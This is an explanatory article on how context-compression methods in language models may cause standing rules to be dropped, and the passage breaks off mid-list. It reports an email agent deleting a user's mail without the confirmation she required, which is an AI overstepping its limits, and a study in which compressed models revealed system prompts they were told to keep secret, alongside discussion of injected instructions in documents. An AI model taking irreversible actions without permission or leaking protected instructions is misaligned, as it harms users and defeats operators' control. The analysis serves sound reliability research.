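# Does context compression make language models lose instructions in long inputs?

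## How models store long inputs, and the ways to shorten them

Context compression methods let a language model process a long input without storing all of it, or without reading all of it at every step. Developers use them because long inputs take a lot of memory and computing time. But a method that discards text can also discard instructions in that text.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent (a language model that can act on a computer) to go through her email and suggest what to delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but Fortune (2026) reported that on her real inbox the agent deleted her mail without asking. In an explanation quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue said the real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation: "During the compaction,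 it lost my original instruction".

The question is whether compression makes a model drop rules it received earlier, refuse harmful requests less reliably, or react differently to malicious instructions hidden in a document. Yue may well be right about her own case, but a model can also follow instructions less reliably in a long input when nothing has been removed. The evidence is hard to interpret largely because these two explanations are hard to separate.

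### Tokens, attention and the cache

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its context is everything it can read when it produces the next token, and its context window is the maximum size of that context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of windows from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and 10 million, enough to read a novel as long as Tolstoy's in one pass.

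In most applications, the context begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Some instructions are standing rules, meant to hold for the rest of the session. Users give standing rules too, as Yue did. A standing rule may be a prohibition ("do not delete anything until I confirm") or a requirement ("end every reply with the ticket number"). It takes up a few dozen tokens in the same sequence as the emails and files, and the mechanisms described below give those tokens no special protection by default.

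That machinery is attention. For each token, every attention layer of the model computes three vectors, that is, lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The key works as a label and the value as the content filed under it. To process token $t$, the layer compares that token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far and takes a weighted average of the values $v_i$:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

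Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the fraction is the softmax function, which turns raw match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. A design in which every token can draw on every earlier token is called full attention. Because the weights add up to one, each added token takes a share of the weight that could otherwise go to a rule. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, note that having more tokens to draw on can interfere with retrieval and weaken recall of distant text, even without compression.

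The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model writes on, so it stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Tan and colleagues give its size in bytes as

$$M = 2\,B\,T\,L\,H\,d\,s$$

for $B$ sequences processed together, $T$ tokens in each, $L$ layers that keep a cache, $H$ stored heads per layer, vectors of length $d$, and $s$ bytes per number; the 2 counts keys and values. The developer fixes everything in the formula except $B$ and $T$, and $T$ grows with every token.

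According to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), the eight full-attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, store 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up about 33 gigabytes, roughly four times as much as the model's four billion parameters at the same precision. Longer prompts also take more computing time. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work of reading a prompt grows with the square of its length.

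Some methods save memory while keeping an entry for every token. Several heads can share one set of keys and values, the vectors can be narrower, or each number can take fewer bits. These methods may make entries less precise, and the cache still grows in proportion to the text. They matter here mainly because developers combine them with methods that remove or merge entries. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, with such a combination, the cache covering the full context takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first model.

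### Where each method cuts

The methods that shorten the context itself fall into five families, and they differ in ways that matter for a rule.

| Family | What goes | Can the model get it back? | Does training include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | The stored keys and values of some tokens | No | Usually not |
| Sparse attention | Nothing; each step reads only part of the cache | Yes, at a later step | Often, but not always |
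| Compressed attention | The separate entries of neighbouring tokens | Only what the merged entry preserves | Yes |
| Linear attention | All separate entries in that layer | Not from that layer | Yes |
| Compaction | The earlier text itself | Only if the software kept a copy | Not necessarily |

**Eviction** deletes entries from the KV cache. An eviction policy selects them by position, by how much attention they have received, or by properties of the vectors themselves. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) defines the compression ratio as the share of entries removed, so a ratio of 0 keeps the whole cache and a ratio of 1 empties it. When a policy compresses a fixed text in advance, such as a system prompt that thousands of queries reuse, it can use the whole text to select what to delete. In a running conversation, it has to select entries before the user's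 next question is available, so it may delete a prohibition that hasn't been relevant for a while.

Eviction policies delete entries permanently, but they choose those entries layer by layer, so an instruction may keep its tokens in some layers and lose them in others. Eviction is the easiest family of methods to experiment on, because researchers can apply it to an already trained model and choose the compression ratio. However, *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard software for serving models has not widely adopted it.

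**Sparse attention** keeps the entries and reads few of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the design as two stages: an indexer selects, and ordinary attention then runs over the selection. The selection may consist of single tokens or of whole blocks. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$,

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s)$$

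where $q^I$ and $k^I$ are small, cheap versions of queries and keys, ReLU replaces negative matches with zero, and the weights $w$ say how much each indexer head counts. The model then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a context of 128,000 tokens that is about 1.6 percent.

The other 98 percent of the tokens stay in the cache. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) points out that this design has to store the complete cache even though each step uses only part of it. A rule that is skipped at one step can therefore be selected at the next, when the query is different. To have an effect, the rule must be among the selected tokens when it applies.

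Training varies within this family. DeepSeek started from a finished full-attention model, trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate full attention's pattern, and then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens with sparse attention. V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start of its training. Other developers apply a sparse pattern to a model trained without one. Tan and colleagues judge this riskier because quality falls once the model reads less than the task needs, whereas models trained with their own sparse pattern can match full attention if the budget suits the task.

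An indexer that scores every earlier token becomes a bottleneck itself. Hierarchical attention avoids this by selecting blocks first and then tokens within them. *HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens, averages the indexer keys within each block, and keeps the 64 highest-scoring blocks. The original indexer then selects from the 8,192 tokens in those blocks. The method needs no retraining and leaves the cache intact, but the paper acknowledges that keeping fewer blocks increases the risk of missing relevant ones. HISA always keeps the first and last blocks, so the first 128 tokens of a system prompt always reach the second stage. A one-line rule in the middle of a conversation may be missed, because its block is scored on an average that mostly reflects the surrounding text.

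*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) uses the same order of selection, also without training, but only beyond 256,000 tokens, where it starts to save time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* trains the model with the restriction. In that model, one layer selects a pool of, for example, 2,048 blocks of 8 positions, and later layers choose their 512 entries from that pool. Those later layers cannot use a position left out of the pool at that step, but it may become available again at a later step.

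**Compressed attention** replaces each run of neighbouring tokens with one entry, typically a weighted average whose weights the model learns in training. A merging rate of 128:1 means 128 tokens per entry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which merges distant text but keeps a window of recent tokens unmerged, reports a cache about 2 percent the size of a common full-attention design's at one million tokens. The model merges tokens before later queries arrive, so it may omit details needed to answer them, and Tan and colleagues describe omitted details as "generally unrecoverable". The model can learn during training which details to preserve, but only those that mattered in its training data.

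A separate model can do the merging too. Li and colleagues trained a small encoder that turns every 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector, which the main model reads in place of the text. They also built an agent with a tool that expands a merged passage back into its original words. The tool can do this because the software keeps the original text, but the agent recovers a passage only if it calls the tool.

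**Linear attention** goes further and carries the whole past in a state of fixed size. In its basic form the state is a matrix $S$, and each token adds its own key and value to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}$$

The function $\phi$ transforms the key, and the model reads the state $S$ by multiplying it with a query. Every token so far contributes to $S$, but the contributions overlap, and no operation can extract token 412 on its own. State-space models such as Mamba work similarly. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 layers are of this kind. Their combined state takes up as much memory as the other eight layers need for 768 tokens, and it stays that size even when the input is a million tokens long.

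Newer versions edit the state instead of only adding to it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains one of them, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up what the state already holds under the token's key, writes in the difference between that and the token's value, and lets older content decay. An early instruction could fade through this decay, or later text with similar keys could overwrite it.

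Developers rarely rely on a fixed state alone. Both Qwen3.5 and the AliceAI model put one full-attention layer after every three linear ones, so a quarter of the layers still store each token separately. Such mixtures are now normal. Of the eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues listed in September 2026, only K2-Horizon used full attention in every layer, but all eleven could still look up stored entries in some way. Most of these models therefore have some built-in restriction on reading or storing earlier tokens, which users cannot turn off.

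**Compaction** happens outside the network. When an agent's history approaches the limit, the surrounding software replaces it with a shorter text, usually a summary written by a model. If the summary omits a rule, no layer of the network can use that rule, and the agent can recover it only if the software saved the transcript and the agent searches it. But compaction is the only family of methods whose result a person can read. Someone can check in seconds whether a summary contains "do not delete anything until I confirm", but can't check a merged entry or a state matrix by eye.

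### Recall, adherence and resistance

Retention means that an instruction is still present after compression. Retention alone does not determine what the model will do, and studies measure at least three different things as "following instructions".

Recall means the model can reproduce the instruction or answer a question about it, while adherence means its behaviour obeys the instruction. An agent might quote Yue's rule word for word and still delete the mail. Most tests of long inputs measure something close to recall. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Xu's group used for HISA, the model has to find one planted fact in a lot of irrelevant text.

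Chen and colleagues showed that compression can make a model break a rule while it still recalls its other instructions. They gave models a system prompt containing instructions and a rule not to reveal them, evicted part of the cache, and asked the models to reveal their instructions. With light compression, the models mostly obeyed the rule. At moderate ratios, they recited the instructions. At very high ratios, they leaked less because too little of the text was left to recite, so the lower leakage score does not mean they were obeying the rule again.

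Resistance means not following instructions that the model should ignore. An attacker hides an injected instruction in a document, an email or a tool's output, which the model reads as data. Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Noticing is separate, since a model may ignore an injected instruction without telling the user about it.

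Text lost in compression can raise or lower the attack success rate. The rate falls if compression deletes the attacker's sentence, even though the model is no better at resisting attacks, and it may rise if compression deletes the operator's warning to ignore commands in documents. If a study reports only the rate, readers cannot tell which of these happened.

### What a fair test holds constant

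Yue's two inboxes differed in size, and only the larger one triggered compaction. The model may have ignored her rule because the summary dropped it, or it might have stopped following the rule in so much text even without compaction. Separating these explanations takes three runs with the same model and rule: a short input, a long input without compression, and the same long input with compression. The difference in how well the model follows the rule between the first two runs is the effect of length, and the difference between the last two is the effect of compression.

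Eviction is almost perfect for this comparison. Chen and colleagues keep the model and the prompts fixed and raise the compression ratio from 0. Xu and colleagues swap one indexer for another inside an unchanged model, which is nearly as clean, but their baseline is already sparse, so the result measures how much the block stage adds, not how sparse attention compares with full attention. Methods that switch on only above a certain length, as LongCat's does, are harder to assess because comparing 100,000 tokens with 500,000 changes both the length and the method.

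Architectures that a model learns to use in training are harder to test, because switching them off leaves a model that has never run that way. The next best test is to compare two closely related models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* comes close to providing such a pair. Sparse attention is the new model's only architectural difference from its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and DeepSeek matched the data mix in the added training to what the older model had seen. But the newer model trained for longer, which alone could change how it treats instructions. Li and colleagues check whether training changed their model by running it on uncompressed text, where they find little drift from the original.

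For linear attention, a proper control would be a second model of the same size, trained on the same data with full attention throughout. That is expensive, and developers tend to spend the money on other questions. The AliceAI team trained models of 5 to 15 billion parameters to compare two kinds of linear attention with each other, not with full attention.

When an inbox overflows the context window, an experimenter can't compare compaction with an uncompacted run, because the model can't read the whole inbox at once. The experimenter can get around this by forcing the summary early, while the history still fits in the window.

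## Why compression could lose an instruction, or sharpen it

Based on the attention formula, one could predict that adding text to a long input weakens a rule in it, even if the model stores everything, and that removing text strengthens the rule, as long as the rule itself is kept.

Suppose a standing rule of 40 tokens sits among $N$ other tokens of emails and tool output, the filler. Suppose also that, when the model is about to act, one attention head scores each rule token 5 higher than each filler token. The softmax turns a lead of 5 into a weight $e^5$, or about 148, times as large. The rule's share of that head's attention is then

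$$\frac{40\,e^5}{40\,e^5 + N}$$

| What the head reads | Rule's share of attention |
|---|---|
| The rule and 10,000 filler tokens | 37% |
| The rule and 100,000 filler tokens | 5.6% |
| The rule and 1,000,000 filler tokens | 0.6% |
| 512 selected tokens, including the whole rule | 93% |
| 512 selected tokens, including 10 of the rule's 40 | 75% |
| 512 selected tokens, none from the rule | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, and only the number of competing tokens changes. The same arithmetic applies to eviction and compaction. If eviction removes 90 percent of 100,000 filler tokens but keeps the rule, the rule's share of attention rises from 5.6 to 37 percent. If a 2,000-token summary replaces the history and quotes the rule in full, the share is 75 percent. If a method leaves out the rule, the share is zero, for one step in sparse attention and usually permanently in eviction and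 compaction.

### Dilution in theory and in real models

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a general form of the first three rows. If at least $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of a target token, the target's weight cannot exceed $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. The target's lead has to grow with the logarithm of the input length to guarantee a fixed share of the weight. In the example, the rule's lead would have to rise from 5 to 9.6 to keep its 37 percent share at a million tokens.

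Letting the model reason before it acts does not automatically help. Bansal and colleagues show that a generated token can pass on no more of the target's signal than the attention it gave the target. A reasoning step could restate the rule near the end of the context, but only if it attends strongly to the rule.

*LongGuard* (2026) measured dilution in six guardrail models, which check text for unsafe content. As benign filler lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The worked example would fall by a factor of about six over the same range, so a lead of 5 seems plausible. Competing text caused the measured drop, rather than length itself. When the extra length came from repeats of the unsafe passage instead, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

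A single lead for the whole model is still a simplification, because compression can keep different numbers of tokens in different layers and heads. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) let an eviction method divide a fixed budget across a model's layers and heads by estimated importance. In a Llama model, layers 13 and 14 kept far more tokens than layers 3 and 24, and one head accounted for most of the tokens kept in layer 27. The number a head kept also varied by up to 500 tokens between inputs. A rule could have a large share in a few heads and almost none elsewhere.

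A small share of attention does not always mean a small effect, either. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output. If the filler's values roughly cancel out, the rule's weak signal keeps its direction, and the model restores its size when it rescales its vectors between steps. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) disabled part of Qwen3.5-9B, which cut one important layer's attention to the right dictionary entry from 83 to 6 percent. The model still answered every question correctly, because later layers compensated.

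Developers can also counter dilution without discarding any of the input. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a softmax that multiplies every score by the logarithm of the input's size, so the lead grows at the rate Bansal's group calls for.

### When selection helps and when it fails

Selection could sharpen an instruction by removing other text that competes with it for attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if attention scores are bounded, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. An attention function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero can keep the same attention pattern at any length.

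Full attention can lose information too. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) prove that when the number of tokens exceeds the dimension of the output vector by more than one, different distributions of attention can produce the same output. A layer that reads a million tokens therefore cannot pass on every detail. They argue that models should read far less of their context, based on this proof and on tests in which large models lost little when the tokens they read were ideally selected.

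Those tests used an ideal selector, which computed the true attention scores of all tokens and kept the highest. Such a selector would always keep the rule in the worked example, since all 40 of the rule's tokens outscore the filler. A real indexer only estimates the scores, and real filler varies, so some filler tokens may outscore the rule. Suppose one in a thousand does. In an input of 100,000 tokens there are 100 of these, and a budget of 512 has room for them and the rule. At a million tokens there are 1,000, which fill the budget, and the rule's share of attention drops to zero. A fixed budget can therefore drop the rule suddenly as the input grows, whereas full attention would gradually reduce the rule's share but still leave it a small one.

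Selection also changes how the surviving parts affect one another. In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that selection concentrates influence on the blocks it keeps and removes the links that ran through the blocks it discards. A rule that depends on a definition elsewhere, such as "treat the folders listed above as read-only", could survive but lose its meaning if the definition is discarded.

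### DeepSeek-V4 step by step

DeepSeek's V4 models both merge and select tokens, so a rule could be lost at either step. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the network. One merges tokens lightly and then selects some of the merged entries, while the other merges heavily and attends to all of them. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, the first two of 43 layers attend only to recent tokens. In V4-Pro, the first two of 61 layers merge heavily.

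A lightly merging layer works in three steps. First, it computes two candidate entries for each token, $C^a$ and $C^b$, and combines the candidates of eight tokens into one stored entry:

$$C_i = \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} S^a_j \odot C^a_j \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{block } i-1} S^b_j \odot C^b_j$$

Each block has four tokens, so entry $i$ draws on its own four and the four before them. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The layer computes the weights $S$ from the tokens and their positions in the block. The weights add up to one across the eight tokens, separately for each number in the entry, so one part of an entry can mostly reflect "not" and another mostly "delete". Since the blocks advance four tokens at a time, the merging rate is 4:1. The 40-token rule becomes 10 entries, or 11 if it starts in the middle of a block, and the next entry also includes a little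 of the rule because of the overlap.

Second, an indexer chooses entries. It merges its own small keys in the same way and scores them with the formula DeepSeek introduced in V3.2. It then keeps the 512 highest-scoring entries in V4-Flash and the 1,024 highest-scoring in V4-Pro. A million tokens produce 250,000 entries, so the layer reads 0.2 or 0.4 percent of them.

All heads in the layer share this selection, so if the indexer doesn't select the rule's merged entries, no head in that layer can attend to them at that step. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes a design that selects blocks of 128 tokens separately for each group of heads, so a rule missed for one group may still be selected for another. It scores each block by its best-matching token, so a single well-matched word can bring in the rest of the rule.

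Third, the layer runs ordinary attention over the selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens, which it keeps unmerged. If all ten of the rule's entries are selected and each keeps its lead of 5, the rule gets about 70 percent of the attention in V4-Flash and 57 percent in V4-Pro.

The heavily merging layers turn each block of 128 tokens into one entry, with no overlap between blocks. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, and the model reads all of them at every step. These layers have no indexer that could miss the rule, but the rule now shares an entry with 88 filler tokens or is split across two entries.

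The outcome depends on the merging weights. If they treat all 128 tokens equally, the rule makes up 31 percent of the entry. Its lead shrinks from 5 to about 1.6, and the entry gets 0.06 percent of the attention, a tenth of the rule's share under full attention at that length. If the weights strongly favour the rule's tokens, the entry may keep the full lead and get 1.8 percent, three times the share under full attention. These figures leave out the model's rescaling of entries and a correction described below. Even with such weights, a vector of 512 numbers has to represent everything worth keeping from 128 tokens, so it might preserve that there is a rule about deletion but lose the condition "until I confirm".

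Both kinds of layer include a window of recent tokens, partly because a token cannot attend to the merged version of its own block. A rule the user types first appears in this window word for word, then drops out 128 tokens later, after roughly a paragraph.

V4 also adds a learned number, called an attention sink, to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's weights can add up to less than one, even to nearly zero. When the selection contains nothing useful, the head can contribute almost nothing instead of spreading its full weight over irrelevant entries. This limits the noise but does not recover a rule that the selection left out.

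The two kinds of layer may also help each other. A heavily merged entry could add a little information about the rule to the vectors from which the next layer's indexer forms its queries, and the indexer might then select the finer entries. This is speculation, but it shows why the shares in single layers are not enough to predict behaviour.

### States of fixed size

Linear attention has no entries to select, so the rule's influence depends on how much of it the state still holds. If the state keeps 99.99 percent of its old content at each new token, 37 percent of the rule's contribution remains after 10,000 tokens and less than 0.005 percent remains after 100,000. Newer designs control this decay with gates, small learned functions that determine how strongly each token changes the state. If the gates stay nearly closed during filler, the rule can last much longer.

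There is a hard limit on what any such state can hold. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove it by counting. An alphabet of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ different strings of length $L$. After reading a string, the model can copy it only from its state, and if the state has $|S|$ possible values, the model can produce at most $|S|$ different copies. For a random string, the probability of an error is therefore at least

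$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

Once the input is long enough, the model must fail on almost every string. Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that avoids this limit because its memory grows with the input. It finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs the token that followed them there.

But the theorem is about copying a whole input, and a rule is short. A 40-token rule from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 620 bits, which fit in twenty 32-bit numbers. The state of Qwen3.5-4B's linear layers is as large as the model's cache for 768 tokens and has about 200 million bits. The model can't use every bit, because contributions from different tokens overlap in the state, but if it could, it would have room for more than ten million tokens. Jelassi's group also warns that a model may have enough memory for the context and still not learn to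 store it. For a single rule, then, the practical problem is keeping the right few hundred bits while the model processes the rest of the input.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba models a name and then a phone book, so the models had to retain only one number. Capacity should not matter here, yet accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. When the researchers put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books more than doubled.

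The cause was timing. With the flag, a simple classifier could identify a relevant entry from the model's internal vectors after one or two layers. Without the flag, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the entry's relevance only some layers later. By then, the text had passed through many of the layers that store such information. When Yarden and colleagues raised the gates for the digits of the right number, accuracy became nearly perfect.

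A standing rule may face the same problem, because its importance often becomes clear only from context. An explicit label such as "standing rule:" might help a state-based model store the rule, as the flag did in the phone-book task. This is a guess, because that task did not test rules.

Most current models also have some full-attention layers, which still store the rule's tokens separately. But Zeng's team found that looking up stored tokens depends on the linear layers too. They took the output of one block of linear layers in a prompt that asked about one dictionary key and transplanted it into a prompt that asked about another. In 99 percent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question, because the linear layers had built the query that the full-attention layer used for its lookup. So a rule can be intact in the cache of such a model and still have no effect if the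 linear layers never build a query that matches it.

### Would a relevance score find a prohibition?

Suppose a user writes "do not delete anything until I confirm", and 100,000 tokens later asks the agent to clear out old newsletters. The request shares no content words with the rule, but thousands of tokens in the inbox are about newsletters. An indexer that ranks tokens by their relevance to the current step might fill its token budget with newsletters and leave out the rule.

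This is a conjecture, and the nearest evidence comes from studies of which tokens models attend to during ordinary generation. *G-KV* (2025) divided the last 512 tokens of a model's output into four windows and found that the most attended earlier tokens differed between windows, especially when fewer tokens were kept. Attention to a token was intermittent, so a method that scores tokens over one window can evict some that matter later. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) also found that many tokens are useful only during a limited phase of generation. A rule against deleting something, which matters only when a deletion comes up, fits this description well, but neither result is about rules.

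There are two reasons to doubt the conjecture. An indexer compares learned vectors rather than words, and the vectors for "clear out" and "delete" may well be close. The rule also has many chances to be selected, since V4-Flash has about twenty selecting layers, which together make some 4,000 selections during a 200-token reply. However, these selections are far from independent, because similar queries tend to miss the same tokens. The rule also has to be available at the few tokens where the model commits to deleting.

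The conjecture applies to requirements as well as prohibitions. "End every reply with the ticket number" has no words in common with a request about newsletters, so word overlap alone could not explain a difference between requirements and prohibitions. A difference might arise because obeying a requirement leaves examples in the recent context, such as earlier replies that end with a ticket number, whereas obeying a prohibition on deletion usually leaves no text.

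### Traces of the rule in later tokens

A rule may still influence the model after compression removes the rule's own entries from the key-value cache. The model computed the keys and values of later tokens while it could still attend to the rule, so those vectors may contain some of the rule's content.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, showed that this happens with a simple fact. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler and kept only the newest 512 positions in the cache. They then asked for the code and scored four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Just after the code's own entry dropped out of the cache, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B still chose correctly in 100 percent of trials, Mistral 7B in 97, Llama 3.1 8B in 82 and the smallest Qwen model in 32. When the models recomputed the last 512 tokens from the raw text, without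 the earlier context, they did no better than chance.

The traces also faded in a harder version of the test, where the prompt announced the code's location at least 512 tokens before the code appeared, and the code then left the cache as well. Glimmer averaged 63 percent and Mistral 40, while the other three models were close to chance. Both of the stronger models have sliding-window layers in their published designs, so training with a limited window may have taught them to pass information along. But the models differ in many other ways, and DeLise and Cromelin do not claim to have isolated the cause.

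Choosing a code from four options tests recall, which is much easier than obeying a conditional rule. Still, the result means that the zero in the worked example applies only to direct reading. It also suggests that eviction differs from compaction, because the entries that survive eviction can still carry traces of the rule. In compaction, the model computes new keys and values from the summary, so they carry no trace of a rule that the summary omits.

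### What training can teach a selector

A selector that takes part in training could learn that rules are worth keeping. Choosing the top entries is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal, which rewards correct predictions of the next token, cannot pass through it to the indexer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore trains the indexer to imitate the model's own attention, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

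Here $p_t$ is the combined attention of all heads to each earlier token, $I_t$ are the indexer's scores, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. An indexer trained this way learns to select rules only to the extent that the heads attend to them.

Adding up attention across heads weakens the signal from specialised ones. If one head out of 64 gives a rule 90 percent of its attention and the others ignore it, the rule makes up 1.4 percent of the target. In a long input that is still far more than 40 average tokens would get, so an indexer that imitates the target well would probably select the rule. There is a more serious weakness after the warm-up, when DeepSeek compares the two distributions only over the tokens that the indexer has selected. If the indexer misses a rule, the comparison at that step leaves the rule out and so doesn't correct the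 mistake.

The selections of trained indexers are partly reassuring. *LongCat Sparse Attention* reports that when the model had to find one line in a long text, the indexer in one layer favoured the line with the answer and the description of the task. The task description is an instruction, although it bears directly on the question. MiniMax's design forces only the current block into the selection, yet nearly every query also selects a single early block. That favours rules at the very start of a system prompt, but possibly only because models tend to give their first tokens a lot of attention whatever they contain.

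DeepSeek also uses sparse attention in the later training stages, when V3.2 is trained on agent tasks. If those tasks include rules that matter long after the user states them, both the attention and the indexer trained to imitate it can adapt. But training probably includes few prohibitions that still apply 100,000 tokens later, which would leave them few examples to learn from.

Another approach is to exempt instructions from selection. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, divide a long document into segments of about 2,000 tokens and have the model write down which segments it needs next. The software hides the other segments but always keeps the system instruction, the question and the model's own response visible. In the worked example, a rule in the system instruction would get about 75 percent of the attention with one segment open,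 and selection could not remove it. A rule that a user typed halfway through a long conversation would not have this protection if the software treated the conversation as part of the document.

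## Experiments without compression: what length alone does to instructions

The attention formula predicts that a rule loses influence as the input grows, even if the model stores every token. Researchers can test this by lengthening an input without removing anything from it. Their results give a baseline for judging the effect of compression, but an imperfect one, because several of the tested models use sparse or linear attention by design. "Without compression" here therefore means only that the experimenters removed nothing from the input.

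### Facts at different depths

Early experiments varied the position of facts, not instructions. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They changed only the position of that passage. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. In the worst cases, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1 percent it reached with no passages.

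In a second task, models had to return the value stored under a random key in a list of up to 300 key-value pairs. Several models again did worst when the pair they needed was in the middle, though Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every position. In both tasks the prompt began with the instruction and ended with the question or key, so the curve shows how well models find data at each position, not what happens to a rule placed in the middle.

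Later models differ in how a fact's position affects their accuracy. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models favoured the most recent text and often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. That would put system prompts at a disadvantage, since they come at the start. *MGAL* (2026) still finds that accuracy is lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs, but that it is highest in the middle when models have to fill in a missing sentence, probably because the models rely on surface cues. Training also changes the pattern. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made Hunyuan-A13B much better at using facts from the middle.

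Text that a model has trouble using may still contain the answer. For this reason, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) rejects the conclusion some researchers have drawn from the U-shaped curve, that the middle is the right part to cut.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) separates the effect of length from that of position. Chroma, which works on retrieval for AI applications, planted a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers, asked 18 models about it, and varied the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the text grew, but it hardly differed between 11 positions of the sentence. It fell faster when the question and the planted sentence were less similar in meaning. A rule against deleting anything is not very similar in meaning to a request to clear out newsletters, so models may start to miss such a rule at shorter lengths, although Chroma tested only question answering.

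Chroma also ran a comparison that comes close to ideal compression. It asked models 306 questions about past chats, once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. But whoever cut the history down already knew the question, which isn't possible when compressing a conversation still in progress.

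### Moving the task itself

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested whether nine models could solve a school maths problem placed at the end or in the middle of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler, using 50 problems per condition. When the filler consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8 percent of those placed in the middle. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, it did about equally well in both positions.

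Newer models have improved with some kinds of filler but not others. When the filler was worked solutions, three of the four newest models solved almost as many problems in the middle of 64,000 tokens as at the end. When the filler was maths problems without solutions, the accuracy of all four fell by 16 to 56 percentage points in the middle, depending on the model and the length. In the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent at the end, so these models often seem to have answered a neighbouring problem.

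Zhang's group cannot rule out that unanswered problems compete with the target for the model's answer. Such competition may be the most realistic case for standing rules, because an inbox is full of requests that might interfere with a rule more than encyclopedia text would. The improvement cannot be attributed to newer training alone, because three of the four newest models also use sparse attention.

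### Prohibitions and requirements in a debugging session

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested standing rules rather than one-off tasks, using 4,416 simulated sessions with 12 models from eight providers. In each session, the model investigates a fault in a web application, using tools that return prepared output. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file containing eight rules.

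Three of the rules require the model to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include the incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headers, code blocks, first person, and the word "however". A program can check all eight by matching text, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

After a few specific requests, the user keeps telling the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and Gamage scores that reply. The experiment has three arms, which differ only in the tool descriptions that the model sees:

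- No extra descriptions.
- Twenty extra descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total.
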